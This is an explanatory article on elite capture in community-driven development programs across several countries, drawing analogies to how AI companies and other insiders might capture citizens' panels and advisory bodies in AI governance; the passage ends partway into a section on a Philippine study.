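# What participatory development programs reveal about capture of AI governance bodies

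## Village development programs, AI oversight bodies and capture

In community-driven development (CDD), a government or donor gives money to a community, usually a village, and lets the residents choose, build and pay for small public works such as roads, wells and irrigation channels. A committee of villagers runs the projects. The approach spread in the 1990s, after donors had lost faith in large schemes planned from the capital. By the early 2010s the World Bank alone had invested $85 billion over a decade in CDD and related participatory projects, according to the research review *Radical Decentralization* (Casey 2018).

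The economic argument for CDD is that villagers know their own needs and resources better than a distant ministry does. But local control also carries a risk that the people who already dominate the village may come to dominate its committee, which generally sits below the lowest tier of the state and whose members the state neither hires nor formally oversees. Economists call this elite capture when it is harmful, and over the past two decades they have looked for it in villages from Sierra Leone to Indonesia.

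AI governance now has similar bodies. Citizens' panels, advisory councils and company consultations give people outside the AI industry some part in overseeing it. AI firms, officials and experts could take over these bodies much as a headman takes over a road committee, though researchers know far more about road committees than about the AI bodies.

### A village's year in an Indonesian program

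Indonesia's Kecamatan Development Program (KDP; a *kecamatan* is a subdistrict) began in 1998 with a World Bank loan, amid a financial crisis and the fall of President Suharto. *Indonesia's Kecamatan Development Program* (Guggenheim, Wiranto and colleagues, 2004) reports that the program grew from a pilot in 25 villages to more than 28,000 villages by 2003. Each year a participating subdistrict, with about 20 villages and 50,000 people, received a block grant, a lump sum of roughly $60,000 to $110,000 for projects it chose itself.

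Each village first elected two facilitators, a man and a woman, and paid consultants in the subdistrict supported them. The facilitators explained the rules and asked for ideas at village and hamlet meetings; the village meetings usually drew 50 to 100 people. Women also met separately. A second village meeting then chose which proposals to send on. A village could send three, and one had to come from its women and another from a women's savings and loan group.

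Next, a team of community leaders, facilitators and technical staff checked whether each proposal was feasible, whether it would help many people, especially the poor, and whether anyone had planned for maintenance. The team could recommend rejection, but a forum of all the villages in the subdistrict made the decision. The forum included village heads, religious leaders, teachers and other respected figures, as well as three representatives from each village. Two of those three places were reserved seats, which only members of a named group, in this case women, could hold. The forum ranked the proposals, and the program funded them in order until the money ran out, so a village could go through months of meetings and get nothing that year.

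*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) followed 608 villages in East and Central Java that had won money to surface a dirt road. A typical village received about $8,800, more than its ordinary annual budget. An elected team of villagers bought the rock and gravel, hired the workers and built the road without a contractor. The team members shared a fee of at most 3 percent of the project's cost.

The money came in instalments of 40, 40 and 20 percent. Before each of the last two, the team had to explain its spending to an open village meeting, and the meeting had to approve the accounts. Olken reports that only 30 to 50 of some 2,500 adults usually attended these accountability meetings, and that most of them belonged to the village elite. Guggenheim and colleagues give a more favorable account, in which about half of those at KDP meetings called themselves part of the poorest group in the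 village. But they counted people at the planning meetings, where villagers said what they wanted. One of these researchers was also a senior official at the planning agency that coordinated the program.

Other countries used different designs. Afghanistan's National Solidarity Programme, which began in 2003, required each village to elect a council by secret ballot, with small clusters of families each choosing one man and one woman. *Randomized Impact Evaluation of Afghanistan's National Solidarity Programme* (Beath, Christia and Enikolopov, 2013) reports that villages received $200 per household, up to $60,000, with an average grant of $33,000. Villages did not have to compete with their neighbors for grants, but the process was slow. Organizing the election took about six months, another year passed before work began, and construction lasted nine months on average.

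Programs differ most in how much they spend on facilitation, which means paying outsiders to explain the rules, convene meetings and encourage excluded groups to take part. In Sierra Leone, where each village received $4,677, Casey reports that the program spent 63 cents on facilitation and training for every dollar of grant. Facilitators spent a total of about six months in each village over three and a half years. The first phase of a program in the Democratic Republic of Congo offered four days of technical training, and fewer than 1% of the intended beneficiaries took part in it.

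### Elite control and elite capture

A village's elite are the people who had more power than others before the program arrived, through office, wealth, kinship or standing. Elite capture occurs when they use their power over a collective decision to benefit themselves at the expense of those the decision was meant to serve. The International Growth Centre's *Community Driven Development and Elite Capture* defines it similarly, as part of the community organizing to further its own interest to the detriment of the rest.

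Elite control is a weaker condition than capture. It requires only that elites dominate the decision, whether or not anyone loses by it. A headman who picks the site of the new well by himself controls the project, and he captures it if he puts the well in his own yard.

Elites controlled decisions in two villages in Sumatra, but the other residents fared very differently. Lucas (2016), in *Elite Capture and Corruption in two Villages in Bengkulu Province, Sumatra*, studied both in 2010 and 2011, when KDP's successor was funding works there. In Bandar Agung, the headman ran every project himself, took a 20 percent kickback from project budgets and skimmed his staff's salaries, while village officials got priority for cattle and housing. One resident, a member of the elite but outside the ruling group, spoke of "intertwining circles of leadership, family and money." In Ladang Palembang, the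 headman also took a cut, of 5 percent, but he and other local leaders worked with a conservation group to protect the forests around the village's springs, and a piped water project drew on one of the springs.

The distinction between elite control and elite capture matters for measurement, because counting the rich and well connected on a committee measures only control. *Can the Design of Community-Driven Development Reduce the Risk of Elite Capture?* (Fritzen 2006) describes earlier case studies by Aniruddha Dasgupta and Victoria Beard in seven localities of an Indonesian urban program. Benefits still reached the poor where elites controlled the project, and the poor got less where power was most evenly spread. Seven cases are weak evidence, particularly as Dasgupta and Beard chose places with a strong record of collective action, but they are enough to show that an elite majority does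 not prove capture. Likewise, an AI panel full of engineers has not necessarily been captured.

The threat can also come from outside the village. The World Bank (2008) warned its project staff about "development brokers", people from urban organizations who gain leadership positions in a village and control of its development money.

### What a randomized trial can show

Much of the strongest evidence on CDD comes from randomized trials, in which researchers assign a program or a rule by lot. Afghanistan's program could fund only 40 villages in each new district, and those districts had about 80 on average, so a lottery was a fair way to choose. Beath and colleagues matched 500 villages in pairs and randomly picked the 250 that would enter the program. The two groups were therefore alike on average in wealth, leadership and everything else at the start, so the researchers could attribute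 later differences to the program. Observational studies, which compare cases as they are found, lack this protection. Fritzen surveyed 250 localities, some with elected project boards and others with boards appointed by an official. The places that held elections may well have differed from the rest beforehand.

Researchers can also randomize a single rule, and these trials are more useful to anyone designing a committee. Among the Afghan villages that received the program, Beath and colleagues randomly assigned half to choose their projects by referendum and half to choose them at a community meeting. Olken randomly assigned government audits and, separately, invitations to the accountability meetings. He announced both only after each village had fixed its design and budget, so that villagers could not choose a different road project in response. He also assigned the audits to whole subdistricts,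 because auditors visiting one village might have frightened officials in the next.

A trial estimates an average effect on the outcomes measured in the places that took part. It often doesn't show why the effect arose, and the effect may not recur elsewhere. Casey reviews seven CDD programs, most of them in countries at war or just out of it, while the World Bank alone was supporting some 400 projects under a broader definition. Hatlebakk (2022), in *Community driven development in fragile contexts*, argues that results depend so heavily on local power relations and program design that an evaluation of any one program has limited validity outside it. Casey is more hopeful because the same basic components have now been tested in very different settings. Both would presumably hesitate to apply a result from a road project in Java to an AI company's consultation, where no comparable body of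 trials exists.

### AI oversight bodies and their insiders

In AI governance, the counterpart of the village elite is the insider, a person or organization that already has power over the matter under oversight. Insiders include the company that develops a system, the agency that deploys it, and experts with ties to either. In the opinion article *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) complains that a handful of American executives and officials are settling the most important questions in private. One of Austin's examples is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up and funding to coordinate safety testing and incident reports. If the companies run such a body alone, they already control it, so the question of capture arises only when outsiders have a formal role.

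A participatory AI oversight body is a panel, council, assembly or consultation through which people outside the developer and the deploying agency help to oversee AI. By late 2026 there were four main kinds, and campaigners were proposing a fifth.

A citizens' assembly brings together ordinary residents, chosen by sortition (a lottery, usually balanced to match the population), to hear evidence and agree on recommendations. Belgium held one on AI in 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union, with 60 residents meeting over three weekends. The lottery keeps insiders out of the seats, but they still take part as the officials who set the question and the experts who brief the members. Most members arrive knowing little about the subject.

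Standing advisory councils last longer and usually give insiders seats openly. The EU's AI Act provides for an advisory forum whose members the European Commission appoints from industry, start-ups, smaller firms, civil society and academia. The law therefore gives regulated companies seats alongside organizations with much smaller staffs. The Commission is also an insider, though of a different kind, because it picks its own advisers.

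In a company-run consultation, the developer asks the public how its systems should behave. OpenAI did this in 2025, when it surveyed about a thousand people around the world and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should act. The company wrote the questions, read the answers and decided which changes to make, so it controlled more steps of the process than the KDP's rules gave any village headman.

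Some public agencies create their own advisory panels. In the English West Midlands, the police force and the elected commissioner who oversees it set up an ethics committee in 2019 to advise on the force's data-analysis projects. The insiders are the officers and data scientists who bring proposals to the committee, and they know the systems far better than its members do. The force does not have to follow the committee's advice.

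The proposed fifth kind would work at the international level. The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation part of international AI governance, especially the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and other interested parties. It launched a white paper around a series of events in Geneva in July 2026 and published recommendations for the next Dialogue at the end of that month. In September it was holding workshops to design a toolkit for communities to run their own assemblies. Connected by Data, a British campaign group, serves as interim secretariat. The chief insiders would be the governments that control the Dialogue and the companies that lobby them. No AI developer appears among the campaign's 30 or so supporters, but several supporters organize assemblies for a living and so have a stake in the format,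 a little like the World Bank's development brokers.

People who work on public participation already see the danger. Davies's *Participatory Governance of AI* reports on a session at a summit of the Open Government Partnership, an alliance of governments and civil society groups. Speakers said that lawmaking on new technologies tends to favor technical experts and academics over the citizens whom the laws affect. They also said, however, that officials and the public are often learning about AI at the same time, so the gap in knowledge between them may be narrower than on older subjects. A narrower gap is plausible between the public and a ministry, but much less plausible between the public and a company that builds AI models.

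### Where capture can enter

Insiders can gain hold of a participatory body, in a village or in AI governance, at six points:

- Seats: who may sit on the body, and who chooses them. The KDP reserved places for women; the European Commission appoints its own advisers.
- Voice: who turns up, who speaks and whom the others heed. An open meeting in Java could mean 40 people out of 2,500.
- Agenda: who draws up the options. In Afghanistan the village council wrote the list of projects even where the villagers then voted in a referendum. At the summit that Davies describes, one challenge was whether participation is genuine when the use of AI is already assumed.
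- Authority: what the body's mandate is, meaning the decisions it is formally entitled to make, and what happens when an older power disagrees. The KDP's forum of villages had the final say over which projects got money. Most AI panels can only advise.
- Money: who pays for the body and who holds the account. A village team handled the grant itself, whereas a company consultation runs on the company's budget.
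- Outside checks: who can inspect the results and impose a penalty. A KDP project ordinarily had about a 4 percent chance of a government audit. Austin's objection to the AI companies' new standards authority is that no public regulator stands behind it, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission stands behind the self-regulatory body for stockbrokers on which the companies modeled it.

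## Why insiders capture local bodies

Village leaders usually know which households are destitute, but they may have little reason to help them. Local landlords also have more influence over village institutions than over a national ministry. *Pro-poor targeting and accountability of local governments in West Bengal* (Bardhan and Mookherjee, 2006) quotes a 1989 warning from the economists Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen that leaving relief to local institutions where the poor are also powerless can be "at best indiscriminate and at worst blatantly iniquitous."

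Decentralization therefore trades ignorance for a risk of capture if local elites are harder to restrain than national ones. This belief about local elites goes back to the *Federalist Papers* of 1787, and it was common in the American civil rights era among people who wanted the federal government to protect minorities. In *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels*, Bardhan and Mookherjee (2000) found that economists had hardly examined the belief, and built a model of elections to work out when it holds.

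### Informed voters, uninformed voters and a lobby

In the model, two parties compete for a district of poor, middle-income and rich voters. Each party announces a policy before the election and keeps to it afterwards. In each class, informed voters compare how well off each party's policy would leave them, while uninformed voters respond to campaign spending. Both kinds of voter also have party loyalties. The rich are at least as well informed as the middle class, and the middle class is better informed than the poor.

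Only the rich have a lobby. Some of them pay into it while the others free-ride, and the lobby offers both parties campaign money on terms that depend on the policies they adopt. A party can therefore please informed voters with its policy, or please the lobby and spend the lobby's money on uninformed voters. To win as many votes as it can, it ends up choosing the policy that maximizes a weighted sum of the voters' welfare, with these weights:

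- a poor voter: α_p
- a middle-income voter: α_m
- a rich voter: α_r + ℓχG

Here α is the informed share of each class, ℓ is the share of the rich who contribute to the lobby, and G is the party's chance of winning. G matters because the lobby gains from a party's promise only if that party wins, so it pays more for promises from the likely winner. The last term, χ, measures how many votes campaign money brings in. It equals the uninformed share of the electorate times a constant, h, for how easily spending sways uninformed voters. If everyone were informed, each α would be 1, χ would be zero, and all voters would count equally.

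This example uses invented numbers to show how the parts interact. A district has 100 voters, of whom 60 are poor, 30 middle-income and 10 rich. Half of the poor, 70 percent of the middle-income voters and 90 percent of the rich are informed, which leaves 40 voters uninformed. Half of the rich contribute, the parties have equal chances, and h is 4. The extra weight of a rich voter is then 0.5 × (4 × 0.4) × 0.5, or 0.4. If the informed share of the poor falls to a quarter and nothing else changes, 55 voters are uninformed.

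| | 40 uninformed voters | 55 uninformed voters |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of one poor voter | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Weight of one rich voter | 1.30 | 1.45 |
| Rich weight divided by poor weight | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| The same ratio with no lobby | 1.8 | 3.6 |

After the change, the ten rich voters have a combined weight of 14.5, almost as much as the 60 poor voters' 15. Most of the shift comes from a fall in the poor voters' weight, because fewer of them can reward a party for a policy that helps them. Banning the lobby would reduce the bias, but a rich voter would still count 3.6 times as much as a poor one.

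Weak competition gives rich voters more influence. If one party in the original district had a 90 percent chance of winning, a rich voter's weight in its policy would rise from 1.30 to 1.62. The weight in the other party's policy would fall to 0.98, but that party would rarely win.

### When local capture is worse, and when it is not

Bardhan and Mookherjee start from a case in which local and national elections lead to the same policies. In this case, all districts are alike, opinion swings the same way in each, the national system is majoritarian, and voters are as well informed and the rich as well organized locally as nationally. They then change these conditions.

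Either of two differences would support the old belief that local government is more prone to capture than national government. The national press may keep voters better informed about national politics than about the village council, and a handful of rich neighbors can organize more easily than the rich of a whole country.

Electoral competition can make capture either lower or higher locally than nationally. If districts are alike but each has its own swings in opinion, local races are harder to predict than the national one, so the lobby has less reason to invest in the local favorite and local capture is lower. But if half the districts are strongholds of one party and half of the other, the national race is close while every local race is lopsided, so local capture is higher.

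National parties can also use campaign money more effectively, because they can send it wherever it will win the most votes. In the model, those places are the most unequal districts, which have the most uninformed voters. The lobby's money is therefore worth more to a national party than to most local ones. If returns to spending diminish, national capture falls between the local extremes, so decentralization increases capture in very unequal districts and reduces it in more equal ones. A national coalition government may also be less captured than most local governments, since it must blend the policies of both parties.

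The effect of moving a decision to a local body thus depends on the place, and Bardhan and Mookherjee conclude that only evidence can show what it is. Their model describes governments in which parties compete for power with campaign funds, and the committees in community-driven development (CDD) programs seldom work that way. In villages, people are more likely to gain influence by lending money or giving others work.

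Bhattacharya, Kar and colleagues (2022), in *Patronage and power in rural India*, mapped this kind of influence in 36 villages in three Indian states. They surveyed up to about 100 households in each village and asked whom they relied on for loans, farm supplies, advice in disputes and political contacts. A household counted as a local elite if more than 5 percent of those surveyed depended on it and it did not depend on them. By this measure, 22 villages had at least one elite household and 14 had none. Villages with elites usually had fewer than four or five, and some of these elites had no connection to formal political office, so a list of council members would have missed them. The survey measured power rather than capture, but it shows how much starting conditions can vary between villages.

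### Inequality in Ecuador and West Bengal

If the model is right, capture should be worse where inequality is greater. *Local inequality and project choice* (Araujo, Ferreira and colleagues, 2008) tested a related prediction on Ecuador's social fund, which paid for small local projects. The study combined the fund's records with village income distributions and provincial election results, and distinguished projects that directly benefit the poor households receiving them, such as latrines, from other projects. Poorer villages were more likely to get latrines and similar projects, but among villages with similar poverty, the more unequal ones were less likely to get them.

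The result depended on how inequality was measured and was strongest for the share of spending by the richest residents. That pattern fits capture by a few rich households better than it fits a general effect of inequality. It is still a correlation, and unequal villages may have differed in other ways, such as in how many homes already had latrines. The fund's officials may also have favored certain projects in certain places. A record of approved projects also cannot show whether elites had already shaped what the community said it needed.

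In the Indian state of West Bengal, the worst bias arose above the village level. The state began holding regular village council elections in 1978, a year after a left-wing coalition took power. Each council covers 8 to 15 villages and mainly decides who benefits from programs funded by higher levels of government. Bardhan and Mookherjee studied 89 villages between 1978 and 1998. In each village, three or four elders described every household's land, caste, occupation and literacy. The researchers matched these descriptions with the names of people who received subsidized loans or free kits of seed, fertilizer and pesticide.

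They could not observe the councils' deliberations, so they inferred political influence from changes in who received benefits. If the poor become more numerous and keep their influence, their share of the benefits should rise. If it doesn't, they have probably lost influence.

The councils did well at distributing loans and kits. Households with too much land to qualify received less than 4 percent of the loan subsidy. That is limited evidence of good targeting, because these households were only about 6 percent of the total in 1978 and 2 percent in 1998, though they owned 43 percent of the land in 1978 and 26 percent in 1998. Landless households, about half of the total, received 45 percent of the subsidy. The share going to the poor changed little as poverty and land inequality rose, though the lowest castes lost some of their share of the loans.

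Public works went less well. Bardhan and Mookherjee judged them by the days of employment produced per rupee. They chose this measure because landless people live mainly by wage labor and would prefer projects that need many workers, such as roads, while larger farmers gain more from irrigation. When 2.5 percent of households went from owning a medium-sized farm to owning no land, employment per rupee was about 40 percent lower. This is an indirect measure of capture, since a village might have good reasons to dig a canal that employs few people.

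The bias was clearest among the higher authorities that divided resources among the councils. A shift of 10 percent of a village's land from small to big owners was associated with nearly a third less in total grants per household. Seed kits also fell, by about 70 percent according to the article's results but about 25 percent according to its introduction. Villages where more of the poor belonged to the lowest castes also received less. So the villages with the greatest need tended to receive less from officials further from the village, who should have treated them better if the old belief about local capture were right.

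Bardhan and Mookherjee attribute the pattern to how easily people could check each decision. Neighbors know who received a loan and who deserved one. It is harder to judge what a culvert should cost, and hardly anyone in a village could see how higher-level officials divided the grants. The officials followed no formula, which left room for lobbying. Bardhan and Mookherjee recommend allocating grants by a public formula based on population and poverty. In the model, the share of informed voters may depend on the decision as much as on the voter, so the same villagers can be well informed about seed kits and uninformed about roads.

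Two other results fit the model less well. The poor did no better where more of them could read, and targeting was not systematically related to how evenly the parties shared council seats. Bardhan and Mookherjee point out that competition may have pushed both parties toward the same policies, which would hide its effect. *Land Reform, Decentralized Governance and Rural Development in West Bengal*, an overview of research on the state, reports that targeting improved as local elections became more contested, so the evidence on competition there is unsettled.

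The study compared villages with themselves over time, which rules out explanations based on fixed differences between them. Reverse causation is also unlikely, because the loan and employment programs were worth less than ten days' farm wages per household, too little to change who owned land. But the elders' recollections may have been wrong, and the study did not examine whether councils favored men or party supporters. West Bengal also had a left-wing government throughout, and its land ownership was becoming more equal, so its good record on loans may not carry over to places with stronger landlords.

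### Ruling families in Sierra Leone

Sierra Leone offers a better test of competition because the number of possible rivals for power was largely fixed more than a century ago. In 1896 the British made paramount chiefs the sole local authority in the interior, and only members of recognized ruling families could hold the office. A council of local notables elects each chief for life. Some chieftaincies have one ruling family and others have many. A chief with more potential rivals should have to satisfy more people.

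Acemoglu, Reed and Robinson (2014), in *Chiefs*, interviewed elders in all 149 chieftaincies to count the ruling families in each. The bottom quarter of chieftaincies averaged 1.8 families and the top quarter 7.7. Moving from the bottom quarter to the top was associated with a literacy rate about 7 percentage points higher, against a base of 37 percent, and similar gains in school attainment. Employment outside farming was 2.3 points higher, against a base of 11 percent. Children were also healthier and housing was better. Land is a likely mechanism, because chiefs with fewer rivals had more say over who could farm or sell it, especially when those people came from elsewhere.

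In chieftaincies with fewer families, where chiefs were more dominant, people went to more community meetings, joined more groups and took part in more collective work. They also thought more highly of the chief's authority. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that dominant chiefs had taken over civic life and used it to stay in control. Residents who depend on a chief's favors have good reason to turn up. Asked whether he could influence how people voted in national elections, one paramount chief told the researchers, "if I say left they go left; if I say right they go right."

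Chieftaincies with many ruling families might have prospered for other reasons, since the number of families was not randomly assigned. Acemoglu and colleagues traced the histories of six chieftaincies and found that the number often depended on chance, such as whether a chief had a male heir or how many leaders an invading war party had. The number was also unrelated to British tax assessments in the 1890s, a rough guide to early prosperity. It was only weakly related to distance from the railroad and the main towns, and the results held when the researchers accounted for geography and ethnicity.

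This is good evidence that competition helped, though six histories cannot establish how the other 143 chieftaincies got their ruling families. The evidence that chiefs captured civic life is weaker. People in poorer places may meet and work together more because they have to repair their own roads, whatever the chief wants. However, Acemoglu and colleagues cite a similar pattern from western India, where villages dominated by one landowning caste had worse development but scored higher on measures of community spirit. The notables who elect a chief are also unlike the uninformed voters in the model, so Sierra Leone supports the general idea that rivals restrain elites, but not the specific mechanism of campaign money.

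### The same forces in AI governance

In AI governance, the counterpart of an informed voter is a panel member, official or member of the public who can judge whether a proposed rule would serve them. Most AI rules are harder to judge than a list of loan recipients and closer to West Bengal's public works, where councils did worse. The counterpart of the lobby is a group of insiders acting together, and ℓ stands for how united they are. The AI companies' new standards authority could raise ℓ, while a public quarrel among developers would lower it. The counterpart of electoral competition is anything that could take a decision away from whoever controls it now, such as a court, a legislature or a rival regulator. A company that consults the public about its own products faces little such competition.

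An equivalent for campaign money is harder to find, since nobody runs for a seat on a citizens' assembly. The closest is whatever insiders can use to sway people who cannot judge a rule for themselves. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked 17 AI policy experts how companies influenced American policy on general-purpose AI. Fifteen described agenda-setting, which steers attention toward some issues and away from others, and 13 described advocacy such as lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of the information that reaches policymakers. Seven mentioned deference to the industry's status, and seven mentioned influence over the media. These counts reflect what the experts had noticed by 2024 and don't measure how much any channel changed policy, but giving money directly to politicians is clearly only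 a small part of how companies try to influence it.

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) argues that lawmaking about new technology is prone to capture by the largest technology companies. A badly designed rule may greatly benefit a few companies while harming everyone else only slightly, so the companies organize and the public does not. Regulators who lack expertise also turn to the industry for it. Dickinson would therefore leave most problems with AI to general laws on fraud, contracts and injury.

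The experts in the 2024 study worried mainly that capture would lead to weak regulation or none, whereas Dickinson expects it to produce rules that protect established companies from new ones. Both outcomes are consistent with the model, which gives extra weight to insiders' interests whether more rules or fewer would serve them. Which outcome is more likely probably depends on the rule. A large developer might welcome a licensing scheme that small rivals could not afford but oppose liability for the harm its systems cause.

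The evidence from Sierra Leone suggests caution in judging AI governance bodies by turnout or by how much participants trust the organizers. *Localizing Development* (Mansuri and Rao 2013) distinguishes organic participation, which civic groups organize themselves, sometimes against the government, from induced participation, which governments and donors set up. AI companies' consultations are also induced, and a well-attended one may reflect the company's reach more than the public's independence.

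The model probably understates the danger in one respect, because it treats the informed share of voters as fixed. AI companies hold much of the information about their own systems and can decide how much of it to release, so they can affect how many people are able to judge a rule. In the illustration above, a fall in the number of informed poor voters helped the rich more than the lobby's money did. A citizens' assembly is meant to increase the number of informed people, but members briefed by company experts may learn mainly what the companies want them to know.

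## How capture is measured and how large it is

Bardhan and Mookherjee's model predicts where capture should be worst, but not how much the elite will take. Measuring the loss means comparing what people received with what they would have received if the elite had had no more power than anyone else. Nobody can observe that second outcome, so researchers have to choose a stand-in for it, and much of the disagreement about how serious capture is comes from their different choices.

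### Four ways to look for capture

When benefits such as cash or cheap rice go to individual households, researchers usually judge who deserves help by poverty, and check whether elite households are more likely to receive the benefits than equally poor households that aren't elite. This requires a good survey of what each household consumes. The method misses anything stolen before it reaches a household, and it is little use for shared benefits such as roads.

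For public works, researchers can compare the project with what residents say they want. If landless laborers ask for a well, landowners ask for an irrigation channel, and the village builds a channel, the landowners probably got their way. But stated preferences can mislead. Mansuri and Rao describe a study of five communities that received money from Jamaica's social fund. The project matched what the majority wanted in only two of them, and educated and well-connected people were more likely to get their choice. Yet about 80 percent of respondents said they were satisfied. The leaders may have better understood what was feasible, or residents may have thought it unwise to complain.

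Asking people before the village makes its choice helps, but whoever runs the discussion can still influence the answers. In São Tomé and Príncipe, about 5 percent of adults met in small groups to discuss how the country should use its newly discovered oil. The organizers assigned discussion leaders at random, and groups led by women were more likely than groups led by men to prefer local clinics to hospitals.

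Researchers can also look for capture in where a project is built. Everyone in a village may want a better road, but the people who live beside it gain the most, and surveys rarely ask which road people have in mind. In Pakistan, Mansuri compared the beneficiaries of works built under a participatory program with those of government works of similar size and cost in the same villages. In both cases, the landless, the poor and people from low castes received a share of the benefits far below their share of the population. Without this comparison, the bias would have seemed specific to the participatory program.

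Finally, researchers can give a village something valuable without conditions and return later to see who is using it. This does not rely on what people say, but it tests only one object on one occasion. A related technique compares a road project's reported spending with independent engineers' estimate of what it cost. The difference, called missing expenditures, does not show who took the money.

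### Four hundred villages in Indonesia

The most detailed study of benefits to households is *Does Elite Capture Matter?* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019). It covered 400 villages in three Indonesian provinces while the government was expanding a program of cash grants for very poor families. The grants were worth $67 to $250 a year for six years, so a place in the program was valuable.

In half of the villages, chosen at random, the government selected recipients in its usual way. It took households from an earlier survey, added others that village leaders suggested, and applied a proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's poverty from its assets and other visible characteristics. In the other half, people at a meeting in one hamlet per village ranked households by poverty, and the government accepted the result without checking it.

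The researchers also randomized who could attend the meetings. Half the meetings were open to the whole hamlet, and 59 percent of households came. The hamlet head invited only five to eight local leaders to the other half, and 15 percent of households were present. Leaders who wanted to favor their own families could easily have done so at these closed meetings.

To identify the elite, the researchers asked residents to name the hamlet's leaders and the leaders' relatives. A household counted as elite if at least two respondents named it. The leaders could be formal, holding government positions such as village or hamlet head, or informal, such as teachers and religious figures. The survey covered almost 4,000 households and included questions about three older programs, in which local leaders had some say over who benefited.

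This table shows how much more or less likely elite households were to receive each benefit than other households with the same consumption, in percentage points:

| Program | Households receiving it | Formal leaders and relatives | Informal leaders and relatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary cash grants, 2008 | 39% | +4.7 | −6.6 |
| Health insurance | 42% | +8.2 | −6.4 |
| Subsidized rice | 75% | +3.2 | −6.1 |
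| New cash grants, means test | 11% | −3.4 | −3.3 |
| New cash grants, hamlet meeting | 14% | −4.2 | −2.0 |

Formal leaders and their relatives got more than their poverty warranted from all three older programs, while informal leaders and their relatives got less. A study that treated the two groups as a single elite could have missed the capture. Neither group had an advantage in the new program, even when leaders met on their own. Formal leaders' families did slightly worse after these closed meetings than after open ones, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

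Alatas and colleagues suggest that formal leaders gained nothing from the new grants because so few households qualified. A fairly comfortable family can pass for an average one more easily than for one of the poorest in the hamlet. In an earlier version of the study, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2013) reported that capture was most likely in villages that had received a lot of benefits relative to their poverty. They found no bias in the government's official list of poor households, but they did find it at the later stage, when local people decided who would actually get the benefits.

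Elections did not seem to reduce capture. Some Indonesian villages elect their heads and others have appointed ones, and capture by formal leaders was, if anything, more common where the head was elected. This is some evidence against the theory that political competition restrains elites, although the researchers did not assign elections at random.

### Why the Indonesian estimate is so small

Alatas and colleagues then estimated how much richer the average recipient was because of the formal leaders' advantage. They used the figures for health insurance, where that advantage was largest:

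0.15 × (0.08 / 0.42) × 0.09 ≈ 0.003

- 0.15 is the share of the population in formal leaders' families.
- 0.08 / 0.42 is those families' extra chance of getting the insurance, 8 percentage points, relative to the 42 percent of all households that had it. It comes to 0.19.
- 0.09 is how much more those families consumed than other households, 9 percent.

The first two terms multiply to about 0.03, so roughly 3 percent of the insurance went to leaders' families because of their position. The last term makes the result tiny, because these families were hardly better off than their neighbors. Recipients consumed about 0.3 percent more on average than they would have without capture.

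The formula comes from a weighted average. Let β be the share of people who would receive the benefit without capture, α the elite's share of the population, Δβ the elite's extra chance of receiving the benefit, and g how much richer the elite are than other recipients. Capture adds recipients equal to a share αΔβ of the population, all of them elite, so the average recipient becomes richer by αΔβg / (β + αΔβ). Leaving αΔβ out of the denominator gives the simpler product above, which slightly overstates the result. But the 9 percent figure comes from comparing leaders' families with all other households rather than with recipients, who were probably poorer, so the true figure may be somewhat higher than 0.3 percent.

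The result depends heavily on how rich the elite are. The second and third rows of this table use invented numbers for an elite that consumes three times as much as everyone else:

| | Elite share | Relative extra chance | How much richer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian health insurance | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.003 |
| Much richer elite | 0.15 | 0.19 | 2.00 | 0.057 |
| Much richer elite, twice as likely to benefit | 0.15 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.30 |

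In the second row, leaders' families behave as they did in Indonesia and take the same 3 percent of the benefits, but the effect on the average recipient's consumption is 22 times as large. In the third row, capture makes recipients 30 percent richer, or 26 percent by the exact formula.

Alatas and colleagues expected that in other places, too, elites would be few and not much richer than others. That is probably true in many poor villages, but it would not have been true in West Bengal in 1978, when a small minority of households owned much of the land.

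The researchers also ran a fuller simulation that gave more weight to gains by poorer people. They scored each program on a scale where 0 meant having no program and 100 meant giving the same benefits to exactly the poorest households. Health insurance scored 61.8, and would have scored 62.9 if formal leaders had had no advantage. Eliminating capture would have added about half a point on average across the four programs. Collecting better data and applying the means test to every household would have raised health insurance to 78.4, and in general would have done more than 20 times as much good as eliminating capture.

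They concluded that governments should worry less about local elites and more about the quality of their data. But the simulation covers only who gets on the list, not theft. Mansuri and Rao describe an earlier study by Olken of an Indonesian rice program in which about 18 percent of the rice went missing. Theft and poor targeting together consumed half to two-thirds of the program's benefits. Even there, giving rice to the wrong households caused larger losses than theft.

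### Chiefs in Malawi

Village chiefs in Malawi inherit their positions, so voters can't remove them. In practice, and with little oversight, they also decide which households receive government subsidies for fertilizer and food. Basurto, Dupas and Robinson followed 1,559 households in 61 villages through four rounds of surveys to see whom the chiefs chose (*Decentralization and efficiency of subsidy targeting*, 2020).

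Chiefs favored their relatives when they distributed food aid. But 27 percent of households were related to the chief, and these households were about as poor as the rest, so the favoritism shifted little aid away from the poor. The last term in the Indonesian formula would be close to zero. However, a measure based on poverty does not count the loss to a poor family whose place went to an equally poor relative of the chief.

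Chiefs were worse at finding the poorest households than a simulated means test, which used a formula based on assets. Their average squared error was 2 to 3.5 times as large as the formula's. But the chiefs were better at helping families that had recently suffered a drought, a flood or the death of their cattle, which the formula would miss.

Chiefs also tended to give fertilizer subsidies to the farmers who could get the most out of them, which is poor targeting if the only goal is to reach the poorest. But they did this mainly in villages where households shared more of their income, so the extra harvest may have helped poorer neighbors too. Basurto and colleagues therefore give a more favorable picture of unchallenged chiefs than the evidence from Sierra Leone does.

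The choice of measure may also explain why earlier studies in Malawi found more capture. Those studies measured need by assets such as land, while Basurto and colleagues used spending on food. Assets are a poor guide to consumption in rural Africa, and the researchers' own formula explained only about a third of the variation in consumption. Basurto and colleagues may still have understated the errors, because their survey left out people with bank accounts, who were richer than average.

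### Overridden preferences in the Philippines

*Who Is at the Wheel When Communities Drive Development?* (Labonne and Chase 2009) studied 1,200 households in 66 communities in a Philippine CDD program in which villages competed for funding. According to Mansuri and Rao, it was the only study published by 2013 that had recorded what people wanted before the projects were chosen.

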